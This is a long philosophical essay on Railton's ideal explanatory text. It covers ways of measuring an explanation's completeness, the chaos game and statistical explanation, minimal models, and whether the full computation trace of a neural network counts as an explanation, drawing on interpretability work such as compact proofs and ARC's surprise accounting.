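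The ideal text may also be infinite. If it answers infinitely many independent questions, an explanation that settles three of them and one that settles three hundred both leave infinitely many open, and both convey 0 per cent of the text. We could still compare the number of bits they convey, 3 against 300, but this wouldn't measure how close either explanation is to the ideal.

Even the number of bits can be a poor measure of closeness when a quantity varies continuously. Suppose a car's speed could be anything from 0 to 64 metres per second, with equal probability. Saying it was between 13 and 15 narrows it to 2/64 of the range and conveys 5 bits. Saying it was exactly 14 narrows it to a single point, which has probability zero, and so conveys infinitely many bits. One exact figure would then count for more than any finite list of causes, even if the speed hardly mattered.

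Lloyd and Anderson question whether explanation is a matter of degree. They think a terse statement can be fully explanatory in the context in which someone asks for it. If so, it doesn't matter that "I knocked over the ink" conveys only a vanishingly small share of an infinite text.

### Ranking without numbers

We could rank explanations without numbers, placing one above another only when it includes everything in the other and something more. The mechanic who mentions the brakes and the ice then does better than one who mentions only the brakes. Railton's principle about implication supports this ranking, which also avoids several of the difficulties above. Splitting the question about the brakes doesn't change what implies what, and an infinite text is no obstacle because we compare the explanations directly with each other.

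The drawback is that most explanations can't be compared. In the crash example, there are 255 ways to settle at least one of the eight questions correctly, and so 32,385 pairs of different explanations. One explanation includes the other in only 6,050 of these pairs, fewer than one in five. Neither "the brakes failed" nor "the road was icy" includes the other, though this is the kind of pair we would want to rank.

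Closeness is even harder to measure when explanations are slightly false. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Half of the proof concerns adding truths. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood f, and we add a truth t that it didn't already imply. The new theory also implies "t and f", which is false and which the old theory didn't imply. So a false theory that gains a true consequence also gains a false one. If we ranked explanations by this definition, we could not say that a calculation of Mars's orbit that ignores the other planets is better than one that also gets the sun's mass wrong.

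Ranking by inclusion preserves Railton's thought that the complete text ranks above every partial explanation, whatever anyone thinks. But it treats every addition as an improvement, so "the brakes failed, and the number of contributing factors is odd" ranks above "the brakes failed".

### Giving some facts more weight

Another repair is to weight some parts of the text more heavily than others. Northcott (2004), in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, argues that theories of approximate truth need a similar weighting, because two errors can be equally serious logically but differ greatly in importance.

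Suppose we give the question about the brakes 50 points, those about the ice and the tyres 20 each, and the other five 2 each, for a total of 100. The mechanic scores 50 and the officer 40. The remark about the odd number and McCarthy's "either/or" statement score nothing because neither settles any of the eight questions. If we split the question about the brakes into four, one for each wheel, and divide its 50 points among them, the mechanic still scores 50. This method works even for an infinite text if the weights shrink fast enough. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so a finite explanation can convey a positive share of the whole.

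This works very well, but only because of the weights and the choice of questions, neither of which we can get from the ideal text. Weighting each factor by how much difference it made to the outcome may not justify the scores. If either working brakes or the absence of ice would have kept the car on the road, it is hard to see why one factor should get 50 points and the other 20. If we weight facts by their generality or by the question someone has asked, we again bring in a standard of good explanation, and different standards can rank the same two explanations differently.

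A weighted measure can be objective if the weights reflect how much each factor affected the outcome, because people can then be wrong about them. The ideal text also remains useful as a list of the truths an explanation might contain. But two people who agree about everything in the text could still disagree about which explanation is closer to it, because they weight its parts differently.

### Measuring what a person grasps

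Some philosophers compare people's understanding with an ideal instead of comparing explanations with a text. Kelp (2015) argues in *Understanding Phenomena* that someone understands a phenomenon as well as possible if she knows everything there is to know about it and her knowledge is as well connected as it can be. The closer a person comes to this, the better she understands the phenomenon.

Kelp uses litmus paper to show why connections matter. A man knows that a substance turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the substance was an acid and that this is why the paper changed colour. But he understands little, because he heard each fact from a different person in a different language and hasn't yet put them together.

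*Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2023) illustrates the point with a falling cannonball. If we add numbers and have it drop 20 metres, Newton's laws give it an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, so it falls for about 2.02 seconds and lands at 19.8 metres per second. We can also equate the potential energy it loses, mgh, with the kinetic energy it gains, ½mv², which gives the same speed, v = √(2 × 9.8 × 20) = 19.8. Someone could know both explanations without realising that the second follows from Newton's laws, and would understand the fall better once she saw this. Seeing it would not raise the count of possibilities she can exclude, so Kelp's account captures something about organisation that Railton's measure leaves out.

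Kelp's ideal is even larger than Railton's text. It includes every truth about the phenomenon and its place among other phenomena, whether or not these truths explain anything. Kelp includes the truths that don't explain because they can still improve understanding. Suppose a student learns from a teacher why heavy and light bodies fall with the same acceleration. She then hears Aristotle's rival account, on which heavier bodies fall faster, and can't tell which to accept. Later she learns Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy and a light body tied together, which shows that Aristotle's account can't be right. Kelp says that she now understands the phenomenon better, although she knows the same correct explanation as before. That seems plausible, but an ideal that includes every truth of this kind, like the complete account of Vesuvius's eruption that Hempel rejected, has no clear boundary.

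Kelp also does not say how to measure distance from the ideal, and he observes that nobody else has a detailed account of degrees of understanding. In his view, whether someone understands a phenomenon at all depends on the task set by the context. The person understands it if she knows enough to be likely to succeed at that task, given the necessary skills. A child may understand the geography of Scotland well enough for a school test but not for a professorship.

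Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, stays closer to Railton. He calls the set of all correct explanations of a fact and the relations between them the fact's explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, a person who grasps the nexus more completely understands better why the fact holds. For example, an atmospheric physicist understands why the sky is blue better than her first-year student does, because she knows everything he knows about it and much more.

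For Khalifa, completeness depends on how many explanations and relations a person grasps, how important they are, and how detailed her grasp of them is. He offers no formula for combining these and says he needs none, because science often progresses as in Susan's case, by adding to what people already grasp. This is ranking by inclusion again, now applied to people. When each of two people is ahead in a different respect, Khalifa says there may be no clear answer as to whose grasp is more complete, or that which respect matters more may depend on the context.

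The nexus also contains judgements of quality. For Khalifa, an explanation is correct only if it cites something that makes a difference to the fact and meets the standards appropriate to the case, which can depend on the discipline and the inquirer's interests. His nexus also includes relations between correct explanations, such as one being *better* than another. For example, oxygen helps to explain any fire but is rarely the best explanation of one. So we can't use closeness to the nexus to find out what makes one explanation better than another, because we need to know that already to say what the nexus contains.

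Khalifa explicitly starts by defining what it takes for one person to understand better than another, and then says that someone understands ideally if nobody could possibly understand better. If many pairs of people can't be ranked, several people could meet this definition in different ways, and none of them would rank above the others. Khalifa keeps Railton's thought that our actual understanding falls short of an ideal, but he derives the ideal from the ranking, which is the reverse of what Railton hoped to do.

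## Whether complete accounts of single cases explain general patterns

The mechanic and the police officer were both explaining one car crash. We can also ask why cars in general crash more often on icy roads, and much of science deals with such patterns. Railton's ideal explanatory text is a complete account of a single outcome. In 1992 the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that such accounts, however complete, can't explain why many outcomes are alike, and he illustrated this mainly with a game of dice.

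### The chaos game

Suppose a player starts at corner 1 of a triangle whose corners are numbered 1, 2 and 3. On each roll of a three-sided die, the player moves halfway towards the corner with the number rolled and draws a dot there. If the first roll is a 3, for example, the first dot goes halfway between corners 1 and 3. After a few thousand rolls, the dots form a Sierpinski triangle. This is a triangle with its middle quarter missing, which leaves three triangles of half the size, each with its own middle quarter missing, and so on without end.

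Doubling the length of a line gives 2 copies of the original, doubling the sides of a square gives 4, or 2², and doubling the sides of a Sierpinski triangle gives 3. The triangle's dimension is therefore the number d for which 2ᵈ = 3, which is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585. Nearly every long run of the game produces a figure with this dimension.

Each roll moves the dot into the half-size triangle at the corner rolled. The last roll therefore determines which of the three half-size triangles the dot is in, the last two rolls determine which of nine smaller triangles, and the last five which of 243, each 1/32 the size of the original. A run that contains every possible sequence of five rolls puts at least one dot in each of the 243.

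Some runs don't. If the die always lands on 2, the dots approach corner 2, and if it keeps repeating 1, 2, 3, they settle into a cycle around three points. But such runs are very rare with a fair die. We can cut a run of 20,000 rolls into 4,000 blocks of five. The probability that a particular five-roll sequence is missing from every block is (242/243)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 7 in 100 million. The probability that any of the 243 possible sequences is missing from every block is at most 243 times this, which is less than 1 in 50,000.

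If the rolls never stop, the probability is 1 that every finite sequence turns up, and the dots then come as close as we like to every point of the figure. Caban and Strobin (2026), in *A non-logarithmic approach to the rate of convergence of the deterministic chaos game*, say that this is probably the simplest explanation of why the game works. The die needn't be fair, as long as every number can come up. Barnsley and Vince (2010), in *The Chaos Game on a General Iterated Function System*, prove that the rolls needn't be independent either, under fairly weak conditions.

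### What the roll-by-roll account leaves out

In *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, Daniel Cohnitz sets out Batterman's objection before answering it. Suppose that dice obey classical mechanics, so that how someone throws a die determines how it lands. Each result then had a probability of 1, and Railton's text for a deterministic process can include no other probability. In that text, each result follows from the throw, and each dot in the drawing follows from the result and the rules of the game. The text is then a complete account of one drawing.

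Batterman asks why runs of dice rolls *normally* draw this figure. Accounts of individual drawings don't answer that. The usual answer relies on the strong law of large numbers. If rolls are independent and each number has a probability of 1/3, then with probability 1 the proportion of rolls that land on each number approaches 1/3, and the proportion for each sequence of five rolls approaches 1/243. Every five-roll sequence therefore turns up, and the figure appears. But this answer uses the probability 1/3, which the ideal text excludes, so the text seems to leave out what explains the pattern.

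Batterman thinks many explanations in physics have the same structure. Physicists argue that a system's starting conditions have certain statistical properties, then prove that a system with those properties will almost certainly show the pattern being explained in the long run.

### Cohnitz's defence

Cohnitz defends two claims about the ideal text:

- If a mechanism reduces to a more fundamental one, an explanation that cites the more fundamental mechanism contains more information about the ideal text.
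- If one explanation contains more information about the ideal text than a rival does, it has more explanatory value.

He treats the first as a matter of definition. The second is a substantial claim, and it would be false if some explanation covered something that no ideal text could cover. He argues that Batterman has not found such an explanation.

Cohnitz points out that Batterman's own model of explanation ends with a conclusion about one system, that this run of rolls produces the figure. The ideal text for the run already explains that, at much greater length. Batterman could answer that the statistical explanation adds something even here. Skow (2014) argues in *The Role of Chance in Explanation* that citing the very high chance that some ice cubes would melt helps explain their melting by showing that it was almost necessary. A list of a drawing's 20,000 rolls wouldn't show that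 the figure was almost necessary.

Cohnitz's main reply is that the regularity is a different explanandum. Railton's models, like Hempel's inductive-statistical model, are about particular facts. Hempel had a separate model for statistical regularities, deductive-statistical explanation, which deduces a regularity from more general statistical laws. So the texts for single drawings don't explain why drawings are generally alike, but they shouldn't be expected to, because the regularity needs its own text.

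That text still can't contain the probability 1/3. Cohnitz therefore asks what the disputed generalisation means. It says, roughly, that every run of rolls with certain statistical properties has a probability of 1 of drawing the figure. He considers three readings:

- If the probability is supposed to be a basic feature of the process, the generalisation is false, because the process is deterministic. No theory has to explain a falsehood.
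- If the generalisation is shorthand for a complicated law without probabilities, we can derive it from other laws without probabilities once we fully understand the mechanism.
- If it only reports how often the figure has appeared, the texts for all the individual drawings together explain it.

He concludes that, on each reading, the ideal text leaves nothing out. As long as we remember what their probabilities stand for, statistical explanations are still useful because they indicate where to look for a deeper explanation. His title compares explanations to salted peanuts because getting one makes us want another.

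### Do the three readings cover everything?

A probability can be objective without being a basic feature of the process, so the first reading isn't justified as it stands. Rosenthal, in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, proposes that the probability of a result is the proportion of possible starting states that lead to it, provided that the proportion is about the same in every part of the range that isn't too small. For example, suppose a wheel has three equal sectors and people spin it hard enough to turn between 20 and 40 times. Each full turn takes all three sectors past the pointer, so about a third of the spins in any range of several turns end on each sector. The exact strength of a spin determines where the wheel stops, but the proportion of 1/3 is a fact about the wheel. Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, also rejects the view that chances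 other than 0 and 1 require indeterministic laws, and identifies chances by their role in explaining frequencies. On either view, the generalisation about dice can be true in a deterministic world and still needs explaining.

Mathematicians have provided something very close to what the second reading requires. Barnsley and Leśniak (2012), in *The chaos game on a general iterated function system from a topological point of view*, prove a theorem that doesn't mention probability. For the three-corner game, it implies that any endless run that contains every finite sequence of rolls draws the Sierpinski triangle. One such run can be produced without a die, by writing out all the one-roll sequences, then all the two-roll sequences, and so on. Barnsley and Leśniak derive the probabilistic result from the theorem and remark that this is "as it should be".

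But the theorem doesn't imply that runs of actual dice contain every sequence, or that they do so soon enough for anyone to see the figure. Caban and Strobin use a second mathematical sense of "almost all", which depends on which runs begin alike and not on probabilities. They show that almost all runs in this sense draw the complete figure, but at infinitely many levels of detail they take longer than any limit we set in advance. A fair die almost never behaves like this. To explain why people see the figure after a few thousand rolls, we therefore need some fact about how dice rolls are distributed, which the theorem doesn't provide.

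The third reading has a different problem. If people have played the game fifty times and got the figure each time, the fifty texts entail that all fifty drawings look alike. But they give us no reason to expect the same of the fifty-first, and we can't learn from them whether the agreement was a coincidence. Batterman was asking about what normally happens, which includes games nobody has played.

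### One text or many?

Cohnitz does show that some ideal text can cover Batterman's example. A text for the regularity could contain the theorem about sequences, the physics of thrown dice, and the fact that small differences between throws lead to each number about equally often. None of this requires chance at the basic level. Railton's definition of explanatory information explicitly covers general facts as well as particular ones, although he describes the ideal text in detail only for particular facts. Hempel's view that we explain stated facts and not whole events would also lead us to expect a separate text for each stated fact.

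If we accept the reply, we have to give up the idea that a phenomenon such as the chaos game has a single text against which we can judge every explanation of it. A record of 20,000 rolls conveys nearly all of the text for one drawing but very little of the text for the pattern, and the law of large numbers does the reverse. We have to decide which fact we are explaining before we can compare the two, so Cohnitz's second claim can hold only between explanations of the same fact. Similarly, a record of every calculation behind one output of a trained neural network does not settle how the network behaves in general.

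This also limits what Cohnitz can say about going deeper. It is always legitimate to ask why dice rolls have the statistical properties they do, and the answer lies in the mechanics of throws in general. Adding the path of every molecule in the die during one throw certainly goes deeper, but it brings us no closer to explaining why the drawings look alike.

### Why gases spread out

Railton had considered a similar problem in 1981. A gas released in one corner of a box spreads out until it fills the box evenly, and then stays that way. Physicists explain this statistically. If a gas had only 100 molecules, each in either the left or the right half of the box, about 96 per cent of the possible arrangements would have between 40 and 60 molecules in each half. With 10,000 molecules, more than 99.99 per cent of the arrangements would have between 48 and 52 per cent of the molecules in each half.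 Real gases have vastly more molecules, so noticeably uneven arrangements are an extremely small minority.

In classical physics, any particular gas starts in one definite state, and deterministic laws settle everything that follows. Railton therefore asks how averages over arrangements that the gas was never in could explain what it did. He answers that these averages provide information about the gas's causal history. Some proofs show that if the starting state of a gas meets a few conditions, then over infinite time the gas will spend most of its time at or near an even spread. The outcome is therefore insensitive to wide variations in the starting state. Railton compares this to learning that, on some account of the causes of the First World War, there would have been a world war even without the bomb in Sarajevo.

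For Railton, other statistical statements summarise what starting conditions are like, for example that closed systems are seldom in certain very unusual states. He says that classical physics can't explain why this is so. We can trace the starting conditions back to earlier conditions but never to a law, so the general tendency of gases to spread out depends partly on brute fact.

According to Cohnitz, Batterman replied that the insensitivity is a feature of the distribution of starting and boundary conditions, not of the causal process. Cohnitz thinks it could be a feature of either, depending on the case, and that the ideal text could include it either way.

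Batterman is right that the process alone isn't enough. If we could exactly reverse the velocity of every molecule in a gas that has just spread out from a corner, the same laws would take the gas back into the corner. So the laws allow starting states from which a gas becomes less evenly spread. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that no general deterministic account can explain why gases approach equilibrium, and that we therefore have to appeal to probability.

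But the distribution isn't enough either, because if the molecules never moved, the gas would stay in its corner, however rare such arrangements are. *Demystifying typicality* (Frigg and Werndl 2012) discusses the popular explanation that gases reach equilibrium because nearly all of their possible states are equilibrium states. Critics find this mysterious unless it includes an account of how the gas moves. Frigg and Werndl respond that typical gases have laws of motion that carry them through nearly all of their available states. They mean "typical" in a topological sense. In the chaos game, "almost all" in that sense gives a very different result from probability, so one might still ask why we should expect real gases to be typical.

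The gas therefore spreads out because of how its molecules move and because states like the reversed one are rare. Railton's text can contain both facts, but not if it describes only what the molecules of one gas did, since that leaves out how other starting states behave and how common they are. To include such facts, Railton has to count them as features of the causal process, as he does in the Sarajevo comparison, so the text for a single event is partly about events that never happened.

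### Minimal models

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, take the argument further with models that look almost nothing like the systems they help to explain. In one, particles on a hexagonal grid move one place at each step, in one of six directions. If particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and some averaging, the model reproduces the flow of real fluids. For instance, it gives the right velocity profile for fluid in a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

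Although real fluids don't consist of particles on a grid, many philosophers would say that the model explains their behaviour because it shares the relevant features with them: locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation (the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same) and symmetry (no direction is special). Batterman and Rice think we also need to know why these features are necessary, why the other differences between fluids are irrelevant, and why such different fluids have these features in common.

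Batterman and Rice look for the answers in the renormalization group, a method of removing detail step by step. In its simplest form, we take a grid of particles that each point up or down, divide it into blocks of four, replace each block with whichever direction is more common in it, and shrink the new grid to the old spacing. The grid now has a quarter as many particles, and under the right conditions its large-scale behaviour is the same. After many repetitions, systems that began very differently can reach the same end point, where further steps change nothing. Physicists say that these systems belong to one universality class. Batterman and Rice argue that the grid model is explanatory because this procedure shows which details don't matter.

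Their other example comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same process works for daughters when females are scarce. In sheep and deer alike, the ratio is one to one if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice as much, there will be two daughters for every son.

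### Lange's reply and the later debate

Marc Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) raises three objections. First, the grid model and a real fluid belong to the same universality class, so if shared membership lets the model explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the model, but scientists never explain a simple model by a complicated real system. Second, belonging to the class looks like one more common feature, which would make the account a version of the view it was meant to replace. Third, an explanation that cites a symmetry can be complete without explaining why the symmetry holds.

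McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, defends Batterman and Rice by saying that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain, which is why many different systems behave alike. The model is one more system that behaves this way. It doesn't explain any particular fluid, and no particular fluid is needed to explain it, so the problem of asymmetry doesn't arise. McKenna replies to the third objection that the resemblance between the grid and a real fluid might be a coincidence until we know why their differences don't matter, so we have to answer the further questions before we can use the model to explain anything.

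Cohnitz used the same distinction between a single case and a pattern to defend the ideal text against Batterman. Both sides can therefore agree that a full account of one fluid doesn't explain why fluids are alike, but they disagree about whether explaining the pattern requires a special kind of explanation or just an accurate account of what the pattern depends on.

Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues for the second option. He says that the renormalization group shows *that* details are irrelevant but not *why*. Similarly, knowing that the cerebellum seems irrelevant to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, doesn't tell us why. The renormalization group also doesn't show why water has the required symmetry while some liquid crystals lack it. To explain this difference, we have to study the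 liquids themselves. The liquid crystals often have rod-shaped particles, which favour one direction.

Povich adds that we don't need to answer such questions to explain a pattern. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical, and their colour and size make no difference. That explains the pattern, even if we can't say why colour is irrelevant to rolling or why all these things are round. If we had to explain every feature we cited, we would never finish, and Batterman and Rice give no reason to stop where they do. Povich therefore keeps the ontic conception but allows non-causal dependence, and like Woodward he judges an explanation by how much it shows about what its explanandum depends on.

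Povich seems to be right that we can explain why the objects roll without explaining why they are round. But this is a problem for an ideal text about a pattern if the text must include everything its contents depend on. Apples are round because of how they grow, and bowling balls because of how factories make them. A text that included both histories would become a set of separate accounts of the individual cases, with their shared shape as one item among many. To keep the text about what the cases have in common, we have to stop at the shape, and we stop there because we want an explanation that covers all of them.

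## What a complete explanation of a neural network's output would be

A computer that runs a neural network can store every number it calculates in producing an output. That record is close to a complete explanation of the output, so we can examine it and ask how good an explanation it is. We can't do the same for a car crash or a gas, because nobody can write out everything that led to the crash or follow every molecule of the gas.

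A neural network is a calculation that contains a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input, such as a picture or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers. These pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer produces the output, for example a probability for each label a picture could have, or for each word that could come next in a sentence. The weights usually start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on a large collection of examples.

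### The trace as a DN argument

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply Hempel's model to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes by breast density. If the network classifies an image as dense, that classification is the explanandum. The explanans lists the numbers that encode the image, every weight, the connections between the units, the rules by which the units calculate, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises, and it would not follow without the rules.

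Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full record, or trace, of a neural network's calculation the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it is a formal proof that a particular input gives a particular output, but they think it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

Erasmus and colleagues put the weights among the law-like premises. It seems better to treat the weights as particular facts, like the starting position and speed of Mars, and to let only the architecture's rules serve as laws, because those rules stay the same whatever the weights are. This division fits a comparison by the researcher Chris Olah, quoted by Rabiza (2026) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, in which the weights are a kind of program and the architecture is the machine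 that runs it.

The network's rules may not count as laws. If "the network" means a mathematical function, the rule that a unit replaces negative totals with zero is part of the function's definition. The deduction is then arithmetic, and no observation could test the rule. If "the network" means a program running on a computer, the rule is a generalization about what certain chips do. It supports the kind of inference Hempel expected from a law, since we can work out what the unit would have produced from a different input. But it holds only because engineers built the chips to follow it, and like Mendel's law of segregation it has exceptions, since a memory fault can break it. A strict defender of the DN model could replace the rule with the physics of semiconductors, but that would make the explanans far longer without helping anyone who wants to know why the image came out as dense. If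 the architecture's rules don't count as laws, the problem seems to lie in the requirement that explanations contain laws, not in the trace.

### What one trace leaves out

A very small network takes a single number x. One unit calculates max(0, x), the larger of x and zero, and a second unit calculates max(0, −x). The output is their sum. For x = 3, the whole trace is that the first unit gives 3, the second gives 0, and the output is 3 + 0 = 3.

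We can also say that the network computes the absolute value of x, its size regardless of sign. This covers every input. If x is positive or zero, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x. The trace for x = 3 contains all the premises of this proof, because it includes the weights and the rules, but it derives only the output 3.

The two explanations also differ in which weights matter. Suppose we multiply the second unit's result by 7 before adding it. The output for x = 3 is still 3, because 7 × 0 is 0, but the output for x = −3 is now 21 instead of 3. So this weight makes no difference to the output for x = 3, but the network computes absolute values only if the weight has the right value.

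"It computes the absolute value" also omits how the network computes it. Another network could get the same result by different steps, calculating max(0, 2x) − x, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 for x = 3 and 0 + 3 = 3 for x = −3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that an account of the first network fits the second one's behaviour but isn't *explanatorily faithful* to it, which would require the account's intermediate steps to match the second network's own, layer by layer.

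The trace of a large model is too long for a person to read. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses, and repeats this for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that uses 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations per token. Someone reading one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to read the trace for a single token.

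Erasmus and colleagues argue that length makes no difference to whether something is an explanation. Adding a billion true premises to a deduction makes it harder to understand, but it is still a deduction. They accept that many bad explanations therefore count as explanations. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replies that they leave out the view that explaining means unifying, on which complexity does matter. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, go further and hold that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, by itself, explain what the model does in a particular context. They say that describing the model as a long series of matrix multiplications only re-describes what we wanted to explain.

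This seems to underrate the trace. The trace gives the steps in the order they happened, and anyone who has it can change a number and work out what would have followed. Sober's verdict on the atoms in Putnam's peg, that they explain too much, fits the trace better. It contains the numbers that produced the output, mixed in with billions that hardly affected it.

### Is the trace the ideal text?

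On Railton's definition, the ideal explanatory text includes everything the output depended on, so the trace is only a small part of it. The output depended on the weights, which depended on the training program, the random starting values and the training examples. The examples depended on the people who wrote or photographed them. If the calculation is nothing more than currents in a chip, the text also includes the currents.

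Most people who ask about a network want only part of this, and which part depends on the question. Someone who asks why the mammogram network classified this image as dense needs the input, the weights and the rules, and can take the weights as given. Someone who asks why it classifies images of a certain kind as dense is asking about a pattern, and a million traces would not by themselves show what those images have in common. Someone who asks how the network came to classify images this way needs the mammograms it was trained on and the training method, and can ignore the individual calculations. Each question has its own complete answer, which is different from a complete explanation of the network.

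The hardware also raises the question of where an explanation should stop. Erasmus and colleagues think that a description of the circuits would be a genuine explanation, but that we can treat the hardware as elementary until there is some sign that a classification depends on it. Rabiza says that practical considerations and people's interests determine the lowest level of description. Railton could include every level and let people choose among them, but then there is no special reason for the explanation to stop at the trace.

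Training matters most when two networks agree on the examples we look at. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly starts getting new examples right as well, and its internal complexity usually falls. If we traced one training example before and after the change, both traces would end in the right answer. We have to compare how the network handles many inputs to see that it no longer relies on memory, and study its training to see why it changed. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and there is still much to learn about why those mechanisms form.

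In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) distinguish listing a network's weights from understanding it. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. We can inspect all of them, but nobody they knew felt that they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised the same puzzle about artificial networks whose connections, dynamics and entire training history are known. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes neural networks as transparent in structure but obscure in their workings.

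Lillicrap and Kording attribute the gap to how far a system can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go that well, and much of what people know about the world may be even less compressible. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No principle would let us derive these facts, so a network has to store them to use them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, their learning rules and the objectives they learn to meet.

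This is good advice for building another network, but it is less helpful for explaining why this network called this picture a dog, because the same code could have produced a network that recognises tumours. A particular output may also have a short explanation even if no short description covers everything the network has learned.

### Proofs that need an explanation

The argument about absolute values proves something about every input, whereas a trace proves something about only one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs about all inputs in networks that had learned their task by training. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models, here with a single layer) to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on an average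 of 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on this accuracy, using 102 methods they had devised. A lower bound guarantees that a network is right on at least a given percentage of inputs.

The obvious proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers, which amounts to collecting all 16.8 million traces. The other proofs use an account of how the networks work. A network gives each number a share of its attention, and each step up in size multiplies that share by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates the output.

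Because the network's structure is simple, its being right on some inputs implies that it is right on others. For example, if it is right on every sequence that ends in 30 and otherwise contains only 50, 30 and at most one of 10 and 20, it must also be right on 10, 20, 50, 30. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the input contains whichever of them would do the most harm.

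| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. The first proof covers every answer the network gives, but someone could check all of it without knowing how the network finds the largest number. The second proof is about four million times shorter, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker.

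Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free values each proof leaves to be filled in by observation, and they use this number to measure what the proof fails to explain. It is about 2³⁰ for the first proof, 2¹⁴ for the second and 2¹³ for the third. Another of their results bears on whether such proofs can grade explanations. Some of the proofs treat the attention a number gets as depending only on its size. Among proofs of this type and of the same length, the guarantees were better for networks whose attention came closer to depending only on size.

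So judging explanations by proofs can favour those that are right about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends the method for judging any causal explanation of a network, because it directly favours accuracy and simplicity. But neither the table nor the proofs determine how to weigh accuracy against simplicity, so they don't settle whether 95 per cent for 34 million operations is better than 70 per cent for 2 million. Kitcher's theory of unification had the same gap.

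A proof can also fail even when the explanation behind it is nearly right. The calculation of attention multiplies four tables of weights together. Replacing each table with a simplified version introduces only a small error, but a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. Here the worst case is orders of magnitude worse than the actual error, so the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, intelligible reason why such errors don't build up.

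*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that in later work on networks that had learned the multiplication of mathematical groups, a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee without lengthening the proof. The main obstacle was that someone had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper therefore gives a general method that starts from a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to separate the first network's activity across many layers at once into features. Its experiments mainly use a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

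The guarantees are still vacuous for the whole model, but not for some single layers. Part of the error arises because the proof treats each unit as if it responded only to its strongest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for about 30 per cent of the features' combined influence on a unit. Penalising interactions between features during training raises the share to 80 per cent, but the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's activity also rises by 20 per cent.

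This is a useful way to find out what a list of features fails to explain, and it doesn't require an ideal text. But the size of the gap depends partly on the proof, because the recipe uses some deliberately crude bounds. A cleverer proof from the same features would leave a smaller gap.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large ones. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but if we treat the digits as random, we expect a tenth to be. A *heuristic explanation* is based on this kind of reasoning. We assume there is no further structure until someone points some out, and the conclusion is open to revision. For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

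ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton published in June 2024, proposes a way to score such explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits using log₂(1/p), the formula for Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure inf. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of yes/no facts that had to turn out right for it to work.

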